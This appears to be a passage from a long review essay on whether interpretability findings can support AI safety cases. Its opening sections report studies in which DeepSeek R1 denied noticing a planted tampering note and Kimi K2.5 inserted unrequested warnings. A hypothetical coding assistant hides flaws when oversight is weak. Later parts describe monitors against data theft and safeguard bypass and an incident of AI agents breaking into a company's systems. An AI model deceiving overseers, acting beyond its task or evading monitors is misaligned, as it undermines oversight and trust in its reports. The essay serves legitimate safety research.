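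In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a case in which DeepSeek R1 concealed what it had found during a maths test. It had found a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of itself, in which that instance claimed to have made the questions too easy so that models could not be accurately assessed for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 often said no. It might have thought the note was outside the scope of the question, but if the note gave fun as the reason for the tampering, R1 denied noticing anything in only 1 of 86 runs.

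R1's reasoning suggested two motives, opposition to autonomous weapons and loyalty to what its earlier self had decided. To separate them, the researchers attributed the tampering to a human whistleblower instead. If the motive were ethical, R1 should have kept deceiving at a similar rate, but its rate fell sharply, much more than other models' did. R1 might have doubted the whistleblower's note more, so the researchers checked how often it expressed doubt and found similar rates, 12.2% for the earlier instance and 16.6% for the whistleblower. They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with its apparent past behaviour, which is neither scheming in the usual sense nor confusion.

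The same approach doesn't always produce a clear answer. In a comment on *Why did my model do that*, one of the researchers wrote that confusion about the user's intent was consistent with all the evidence on OpenAI's o3, "but far from conclusive".

Nobody knows the true motive in any of these cases, so the researchers rely on agreement between independent experiments. This is reasonable, but it can't rule out a different motive that predicts all the same results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests testing investigators on pairs of models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake. In a rough version of this test, both models send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. One was instructed to do so, while the other was trying to pay the friend, and the researchers changed the address in its records afterwards. A good investigation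 should find that only the instructed model acted deliberately.

### What evidence from inside the model adds

Both of these investigations relied on written reasoning and changes to the environment. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal values would help. They built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes, then asked AI agents to predict the results of those edits. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

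This is evidence against using current tools to forecast behaviour, but internal evidence could still help to choose between hypotheses that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour alone. The first two of the five planner-reward pairs for the coding assistant differ in whether it hides flaws it has noticed or overlooks them. If an auditor could show that the assistant represents a flaw internally before staying silent, she would have good evidence that it hadn't overlooked the flaw.

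That would still leave the fixed habit as a possibility, because a model can represent something without acting on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, drawing on ideas from Jack Lindsey, describes how one circuit might drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive, but its representation of an action as wrong may likewise have no influence on what it does.

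### If the model has no determinate objective

Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise the possibility that there is sometimes no fact about which objective a model has. They argue that identifying strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which may be underdetermined for current language models. A model might hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another. Its behaviour might also come partly from the underlying language model rather than the assistant character it plays, in which case blackmail in one setting would be weak evidence that the character is unethical in general.

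Aditya and Gerson's study of Kimi K2.5 suggests that a model can have several motives for the same action. The model had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found that the company's main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs it added a warning to the email. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible reasons for the warning together.

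Some reasons had an effect only when others were absent. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers removed most of the other reasons, including the suggestion that the company was misleading investors. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where removing one component can hide the importance of another. The recipient also mattered, as the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, but a reporter in only 29% and landlords in 11%. Any single objective an auditor wrote down for this model would omit much of what affected its behavior.

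*If we had a misalignment warning shot* responds to such doubts by treating a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. The post compares this to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy means that it will tend to avoid effort in a range of situations, whatever its circuits are doing. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone can't pick out a goal, but they assumed that the agent's behaviour was already completely known. An auditor has seen only some of that behaviour, so a goal that correctly predicts new cases is more useful to her than a record of old ones.

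A report of a hidden objective would then be a predictive description, and the audit should state the conditions under which it holds. Whether the model "really" knew it was doing wrong might have no answer in a single transcript. The post suggests looking for patterns instead, such as whether a model that exaggerates its success does so more often when oversight is weak. The auditor might report that the coding assistant leaves out more flaws as review becomes less likely, even though it can find them when asked. A developer could act on that report without deciding whether the assistant has a goal.

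The developer would have less information to guide the training of a more capable successor. Greater competence should help a model that overlooks flaws, but it may make a model that hides them better at hiding them. A pattern observed in the current model doesn't by itself determine which of these to expect.

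## Whether a safety case can rest on an explanation that has rivals

An auditor's findings become part of a safety case when a developer uses them to support a claim about the system. The developer of the coding assistant could use an explanation of the missed security flaws in three kinds of argument:

- An argument from mechanism: "We found a harmless mechanism behind the missed flaws, so there is no harmful one."
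- An argument from forecasts: "This description predicts which flaws the assistant will miss, and on files of this kind it is rarely wrong."
- An argument from proof: "We have proved that the assistant reports at least this share of flaws."

### What each argument assumes

The argument from mechanism assumes either that only the harmless explanation fits or, by the standard of agreement among rivals, that every explanation that fits is harmless. It also assumes that no harmful mechanism operates alongside the harmless one. For example, the assistant might miss some flaws because files are long and hide others because nobody will review them. The developer's conclusion would then be false even though the auditor's account of file length was true.

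The argument from forecasts doesn't need a unique explanation. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 files at random from those the assistant will handle, and her description correctly predicts what it does with every one. If the description were wrong about one file in 1,000, the chance of a perfect record would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, whatever is happening inside the network. But this result covers only files drawn in the same way. It no longer applies if the developer starts using the assistant on a different kind of file, or if the assistant behaves differently because it detects the test.

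A proof can cover every input in a specified set, including untested ones. The proof has to be valid, but it doesn't need a unique explanation. Researchers have used explanations to shorten such proofs for small networks.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Their explanation was that a network attends far more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 20, 23, 5, 9, the number 23 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as 20.

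The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test this way. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for compact proofs, which use an explanation to cover many inputs at once.

One of these proofs relies on a mathematical property of such simple transformers. In the list 5, 20, 9, 3, the largest number is 20 and the last is 3. Roughly speaking, if the network is right when the other two numbers are both 5 and when they are both 9, it must also be right when one is 5 and the other is 9. The researchers therefore only had to check about 90,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. They also knew from their explanation that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so they could assume the worst order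 instead of checking each one.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. The guarantee becomes weaker as a result.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
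| Use the full explanation, with cruder worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The cruder version calculates the worst case for each of two sources of error separately. The two worst cases can therefore come from different lists, even though no single list would produce both.

The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% comes from weakness in the proof and the explanation, because the networks are almost always right. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use the guarantee to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs this way for mechanistic explanations in general.

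A rival explanation doesn't invalidate such a proof. Gross and colleagues had to show that, for any network, their calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy. If they misunderstand a network, their guarantee is weaker but still true. Someone with an incompatible explanation could write a second proof, and both guarantees would hold.

### Testing two rival explanations

Compact proofs have also helped with a dispute that Lan and colleagues use to argue for auditing standards. The dispute is between explanations of networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. With five objects there are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs to combine.

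In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that it narrows down the answer using sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth position. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the networks that both groups had missed and proposed an explanation that combines the two earlier ones.

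They tested their explanation by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair of rearrangements, they calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network, then how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 7, the pair doesn't count towards the guarantee.

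Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and the calculation took about a third as long as trying every pair. For roughly half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. They found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. Another explanation, based on sets of rearrangements, guaranteed nothing for any network.

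That doesn't refute the older explanation, because someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof, a step that Wu and colleagues acknowledge is informal. But the usual tests were less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the older explanation couldn't be right, the results still supported it. An auditor who relied on those interventions could have accepted a wrong explanation, but trying to prove it would have shown her that something was missing.

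A tight guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because another one might lead to an equally good proof.

### Why the proofs don't yet work for language models

The main obstacle is that small errors can grow as they pass through a network. If each layer can multiply an existing error by at most K, then

largest possible error after a layer = K × (largest possible error before it) + new error

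Suppose K is 2, so each layer can double the error it receives, and every layer also adds a new error of 1. After ten layers the error could be as large as 1,023. The errors in a real network may largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume this unless someone knows why they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in tiny transformers. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error became so large that the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

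Another obstacle was that researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single set of features. In small models that write children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for individual layers of neurons but not for a whole model.

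Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders so that one feature would dominate each neuron at any moment. Keeping only that feature preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This should make proofs easier, although the method isn't yet practical for large models.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms for finding circuits in vision models. A circuit they find can be proven to agree with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. An analyst could find two different circuits with this guarantee for the same range, but the two would also have to agree with each other there, so their differences wouldn't affect a safety claim about the network's outputs in that range.

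Even a practical method could only prove properties that someone can define formally. The largest of four numbers is easy to define this way, but nobody has a formal definition of trying to deceive a user. A proof of 95% average accuracy also allows failure on up to 5% of inputs, and those may be the ones that matter for safety.

### Whether a second analyst would report the same thing

Proofs don't yet work for language models, so a developer who wants to cite a model's internals will usually have to rely on forecasts or on the mechanism itself. If the argument relies on the mechanism, a reviewer should ask whether another competent analyst would have found the same one. In the preprint described earlier, Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, using the name task.

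The study varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the method of searching for a circuit
- the way of disabling connections outside it
- the source of any replacement values
- the measure of success
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines which prompts the analyst uses

Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations, but one search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 52.3% of those, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 circuits that met it into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

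Nine different statements resulted. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is approximately

1 − (sum of the squared shares of each statement)

This figure would be zero if all the analyses produced the same statement, and 89% if they produced nine equally common statements. Mahale found 73.2%. The two most common statements were the contradictory ones described earlier, one about early layers and the other about late layers.

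When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure of success, they still disagreed 59.4% of the time, and holding any other single choice constant left the rate above 70%. The rate fell the most, to the 27% reported earlier, when circuits of equal size were compared by their layers alone.

The search found something real about the network, but not enough for two analysts to be confident they would agree. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size using the full statements, those found by the search disagreed 27.5% of the time, while randomly chosen sets of connections disagreed 42.3% of the time.

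Mahale tested only one small model on one task. The failures to find a circuit were uneven, so one of the four measures of success accounted for 52% of the surviving analyses, although the plan had given each measure an equal share. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations of settings for finding circuits, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

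*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a paper by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard that Mahale cites, takes a related approach by treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and analysing its variance. In Mahale's own results, the choice of prompts had almost no effect on the disagreement, which fell only from 73.2% to 73.1% when the random seed was the same. Someone who repeated an analysis with new prompts but the same settings could therefore get consistent results and still disagree with a colleague who used different settings.

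### A rule for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a developer may submit such a statement to a regulator. The developer lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and runs all the combinations. If π* is the share of analyses that produce the commonest statement and α is the tolerance for disagreement, the developer may file the statement when

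π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, the loosest that Mahale considered, at least 80% of analyses would have to agree. Only 41.1% did.

One attraction of the rule is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But the rule measures agreement, which developers can increase without learning more about the model. For example, they could use vaguer statements or fix the circuit size at 10,000 connections, because all 2,067 of Mahale's circuits of that size gave the same statement. Random sets of 10,000 connections also agreed perfectly with one another, because each set touched every component of the network. Perfect agreement at that size is therefore no evidence that the search found anything, but the rule would still accept the statement.

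A comparison with random circuits would reveal this problem, and the guidelines Lan and colleagues suggest include one. They mainly propose that researchers keep reviewing a finding after publication, on a shared platform that collects replications, criticisms and negative results. They also propose a system that records which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on.

Such a record would be particularly useful in a safety case because, if someone later discovered that an intervention test had supported a wrong explanation, as happened with the rearrangement networks, reviewers could see which safety claims relied on that test. Lan and colleagues don't offer finished standards, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

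### What European law asks developers to explain

Mahale designed the rule with the EU's AI Act in mind and quotes the Act's July 2026 consolidated text. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Providers must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (point 2(b)) and assess which technical measures people need to make sense of the system's outputs (point 2(e)). Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

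None of these passages mentions circuits or requires the explanation to be unique. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic without saying which layer performs which step. Someone refused a loan might want to know whether the system relied on her income or her address, but would have little use for a list of attention heads.

But disagreements about circuits can affect even simple explanations. Mahale also wrote a version of the statements for people affected by a decision, telling them which part of the input had mattered most. Even when this version was reduced to two possible statements, two analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time. If a provider used one circuit to tell the applicant that her income had mattered most, another analyst could use a different circuit to tell her that her address had.

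The Act therefore doesn't require a provider to find a unique mechanism, at least on the wording Mahale quotes. But a provider that bases its explanation on a circuit still needs to show that the explanation doesn't depend on arbitrary settings.

### How OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI introduced safety cases afterwards, and in September it set out how to make one for training a new model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if fully implemented.

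OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as part of a process with several layers of protection, so that other layers can help if one fails. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can access. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access.

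According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some of the monitoring uses classifiers that examine the model's internal values at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of behavior such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

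This uses predictive description. A classifier can detect data theft reliably even if researchers have several explanations of how the model plans it. The safety case depends on how often the classifier misses real thefts and whether that rate will stay the same as models change.

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine its models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that it signed agreements with four organisations in November for assessments that will complement its safety cases. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

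- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An assessor could support any of these claims without identifying a unique circuit. The detection claim is probably the hardest to establish because, as with the lie detector discussed earlier, nobody can test a detector on kinds of reasoning they have never seen.

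Knowing the mechanism could also help show whether the layers of protection are independent. Suppose an internal classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning also misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If one habit of the model hides the same actions from both, 10% will. A developer who claims that the layers fail independently needs evidence about the cases they miss, but those cases may be too rare to measure directly. An explanation of how each layer works could supply some of that evidence, but a rival explanation in which both layers depend on the same signal would undermine it.

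### Agreement on the mechanism or on the verdict

Mahale writes that an audit means "two auditors reach the same conclusion". They may also need to agree on the mechanism, depending on the argument they are making.

Suppose both auditors of the coding assistant now declare it safe. One says it misses flaws only because files are long, and the other says only because the code is in an unfamiliar programming language. Both mechanisms are harmless, but the explanations contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. If the safety case is an argument from mechanism, a reviewer should not treat the shared verdict as confirmation. Each auditor has found an explanation that the other's tests failed to rule out, and there may be a third explanation in which the mechanism is harmful.

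If both auditors rely on forecasts, they can disagree about the mechanism as long as their descriptions make the same predictions for the files that the assistant will handle. But a reviewer has to compare those predictions file by file, because two descriptions can be equally accurate overall and fail on different files. A high agreement rate can hide this, as it does with Mahale's largest circuits. They gave the right answer about 95% of the time, and any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 92% of examples. Two circuits with unrelated errors would match in this way on about 90% of examples, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Knowing where one circuit failed would therefore have helped very little in predicting where another would fail.

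Auditors who rely on proofs need to agree on even less. If one proves that the assistant reports at least 70% of flaws and the other proves that it reports at least 95%, both are right, even if they used incompatible explanations to find their proofs. The developer can use the higher figure. A reviewer only has to check that the proofs are valid and cover the property and inputs that matter for the deployment.

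## Whether rival explanations can be eliminated

A developer who argues that a network is safe because of how it works internally has to rule out rival explanations of it, or at least those that imply danger. She can test the candidate explanations more strictly, choose among them on grounds such as simplicity, or use a network trained to be easier to explain. Each of these methods can eliminate some rivals, but nobody has shown that any of them leaves exactly one explanation of a language model.

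### Stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers who consider uniqueness essential may need stricter criteria than those the paper's XOR explanations passed. The usual swap test covers only the neurons that a researcher has matched to a step of her algorithm. A stricter version would require her to match every neuron to a step or declare it irrelevant, and would test both kinds of claim. That should expose an explanation that leaves out a duplicate pathway. But the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied already use every neuron in a layer, and in theory they can make any algorithm for the task fit. Accounting for every neuron would therefore achieve little unless researchers also restricted the maps.

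Causal scrubbing, which Leo Gao proposed as a measure of progress, is more demanding. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set out its two conditions in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. If a researcher claims that a neuron's value is above 2 exactly when the text is inside a double-quoted string, then replacing a value above 2 with any other value above 2 that the neuron takes on real text should not make the model perform worse. If she claims that a neuron is irrelevant, then replacing its value with one from any text should not make the model perform worse.

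Few explanations can currently pass causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues used a weaker test, mean ablation, which freezes the supposedly irrelevant neurons at their average values. They found the second condition of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy and acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard.

An explanation can also pass causal scrubbing because it contains few specific claims. If it identifies no neuron as irrelevant and no two values as equivalent, the test has no activations to replace, so the network's behavior cannot change. Researchers can therefore use causal scrubbing to show that a specific claim is false, but they still have to decide how specific an explanation should be.

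A third option is to validate explanations against several criteria together. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, as a way to do this. If the criteria were independent and each rejected 90% of candidates, five of them would reduce the 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network to less than one on average.

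But the criteria are unlikely to be independent. Many of those interpretations give every neuron the same values on every input, so any criterion based on ordinary activity will accept or reject them together. A new criterion helps only if the rival interpretations differ on it. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, choosing the right interventions is easy in a tiny network whose pathways are known. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

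### Preferring some explanations to others

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they choose between them partly on other grounds. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, applies this idea to interpretability. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to identify explanatory virtues, qualities that make one explanation better than another, such as simplicity and the ability to unify many observations.

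*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts explanatory virtues such as simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the candidates, or to treat some as more probable before testing, but notes that these virtues often leave ties. Méloux and colleagues still had many incompatible circuits after they selected for both accuracy and small size. In the network with two identical pathways, no preference that treats the pathways alike can choose between them.

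Simplicity is also ambiguous, since one explanation might use fewer neurons, another fewer steps, and a third fewer words. The choice of measure matters because it can favour the wrong explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of this in a tool that rewrites a network's computation in terms of features, each of which can affect several later layers. Anthropic has used these features to build attribution graphs of its production models.

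The researchers tested the tool on a toy network whose true mechanism they knew. The network worked in several successive steps, but the tool could replace these with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. The equivalent mistake in a language model would be to say that each word of the *Lion King* riddle contributed directly to the answer "Scar", when the model had first computed "Simba". An auditor who prefers short chains of reasoning would choose this false account, and would therefore expect that changing the model's representation of the main character would not affect its answer.

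To justify preferring simple explanations, she needs a reason to think the network itself is simple in the relevant way. Training could provide that reason if it pushed networks towards fewer circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, investigated whether it does so in small networks that compute logical functions.

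The researchers varied the networks' design and training and looked for circuits that did the same job. Methods that encourage sparsity, meaning that the network relies mostly on fewer connections, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. One of these was L1 regularisation, which penalises a network for the total size of its weights (the strengths of its connections). Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues also found.

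Task complexity was a strong predictor. As the researchers simplified the task, networks converged on a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits for it. This seems consistent with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found fewer explanations as they added tasks. It also suggests that an auditor could have many circuits to choose from even when there is only one pathway.

### Transformers with few connections

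Gao and colleagues at OpenAI pushed sparsity much further. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of components that kept the model's error below a fixed level, with all other components frozen at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

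In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections:

- One neuron in the first block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
- Another neuron in that block is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the string.

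Another circuit decides whether to close one list or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one list when it should close two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because under a rival explanation in which the model keeps an exact count, a long list would not cause the mistake.

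Gao and colleagues don't report searching for a second circuit that would do as well. They found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance, which is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere. But their bracket circuit shows that redundancy can remain even in these models. The attention layer after the one that computes the average repeats much of the same computation and seems to amplify the result. The researchers removed this later layer, "mostly for simplicity", and scaled up the first layer's output to compensate. They tested whether this was reasonable, but keeping both layers would have produced a different circuit.

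The February 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* comes closest to testing uniqueness. Its author trained similar two-layer models on simple stories. The circuits were again usually smaller than those in an ordinary model, and looked easy to understand.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct pronoun matches the first name. But every sentence used to find the circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

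The author ran the search 100 times on one model from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, so they were following the second rule. The full model got 81% of these sentences right, so it must mostly have been following the first rule.

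The two auditors of the coding assistant have the same problem, and here it occurred in a network designed to be easy to explain. It was also easy to resolve by running the full model on the new sentences. An auditor could test any difference she thought of in the same way.

The search could even find circuits for a task the model had never learned. The author changed the right answers so that a sentence about a boy should continue with "is" and one about a girl with "when". About 30 components achieved more than 95% accuracy on this nonsense task, compared with about 10 for similar success on the real pronoun task. Some components also functioned differently in the circuit than in the full model.

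A commenter on the post explains how a search can exploit the way mean ablation freezes components. The search can choose to disable components whose effects happen to cancel out in just the way that produces the right answer. This weakens one of Gao and colleagues' arguments for mean ablation. They reasoned that freezing components should usually make a circuit perform worse, so a circuit that still performs well is probably genuine.

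The post's author blames the problem on the search program rather than on sparse training, and may have made it worse by setting disabled components to zero rather than to their averages. The evidence therefore shows that a small, readable circuit in a weight-sparse model can still be the wrong one, but not that such models have as many rival explanations as ordinary ones.

The commenter proposes a stricter test. The researcher chooses which components to keep, and an adversary (in practice, another optimisation program) chooses which of the others to disable, trying to make the circuit fail. A circuit that works only because the disabled components cancel out should fail this test. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could break a genuine circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's team makes it disable the same components for every input in a batch.

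*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a weight-sparse transformer can be interpreted one at a time. That would help researchers understand a circuit, but the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### What sparse models cost

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect this gap to narrow but not close, because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and most of that computation is wasted when nearly all the numbers are zero. They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

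They suggest using a sparse model to study an ordinary one instead. They took a trained ordinary model, then trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

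For safety cases, Gao and colleagues propose building a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The developer would then need evidence that her explanation of the sparse model is correct and that the ordinary model works in the same way. Identical behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that the two models work in the same way, as the 30 recurrent networks described earlier suggest. A few successful translated interventions could also be consistent with several explanations of the ordinary model.

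### Stability as a substitute

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that an explanation doesn't depend on the exact examples used to find it. Its method can be added to any program that finds circuits. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the program on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the program includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the program excludes it that often. It makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out of the circuit.

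The guarantee is that every certified decision would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

The researchers state the guarantee with 99.9% confidence. In their main experiments on image classifiers, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph out of 50. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to name a year later than a given year, p was as high as 0.99, and the guarantee covered 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. At that value of p, each run used only one prompt on average.

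The certified circuits were also smaller than the ordinary ones. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the connections and the ordinary one kept 30%, and both gave the right name every time. On ordinary photographs, certified circuits for recognising particular objects kept about a third of the network's channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern) and averaged 95% accuracy, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and averaged 83%.

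Anani and colleagues tested each image circuit only on pictures of its own object, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%. Such circuits may be useful to someone who wants a better crocodile detector, but an auditor wants a circuit that fails on the same images as the network.

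The guarantee also applies to one circuit-finding program at a time. Anani and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the channels, and each led to different certified circuits.

| How the program scored channels | Average accuracy | Share of channels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the answer | 95% | 34% |
| Strength of activation | 82% | 50% |
| Rank among other channels | 82% | 59% |

All of these circuits are stable in the sense guaranteed, so stability doesn't determine which one to report. In Mahale's study, the choice of prompts accounted for almost none of the disagreement between analysts. If that is typical, certification protects against one of the less important sources of disagreement. The protection is still worth having, because earlier work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that rewording the prompts could change a circuit markedly. It also takes little extra computation,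 because the program can reuse most of its calculations. In the researchers' tests, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one.

### How hard the search is

Even if everyone agreed on the criteria, someone would have to find the explanations that meet them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks similar to the blocks of neurons in a language model.

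Many of the searches researchers care about are provably intractable. For example, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can quickly find, for every network, the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Trying every possibility is impractical, since even 100 neurons have 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30. Many of the searches remain hard even when features such as the circuit's size are limited, or when an approximate answer is accepted.

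These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, but not that fast methods will fail on a particular language model. Trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, and Gao and colleagues deliberately trained theirs to have one. But a developer can't assume that her model is an easy case. To establish uniqueness, she has to show that no other circuit exists, and a fast program that finds one circuit doesn't assure her that it would have found any others.

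Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest searches are feasible, such as finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can list the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one at a time. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must break a working circuit. To find such a point, she can test the circuit that remains at the middle of the list, then at the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This search takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

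The search gains speed by giving up the guarantee of a unique circuit, since searching in a different order can lead to a different one. For large models, developers will probably have to rely on searches like this or on programs with no guarantee at all, and neither can rule out every rival explanation.

### Reporting the explanations that remain

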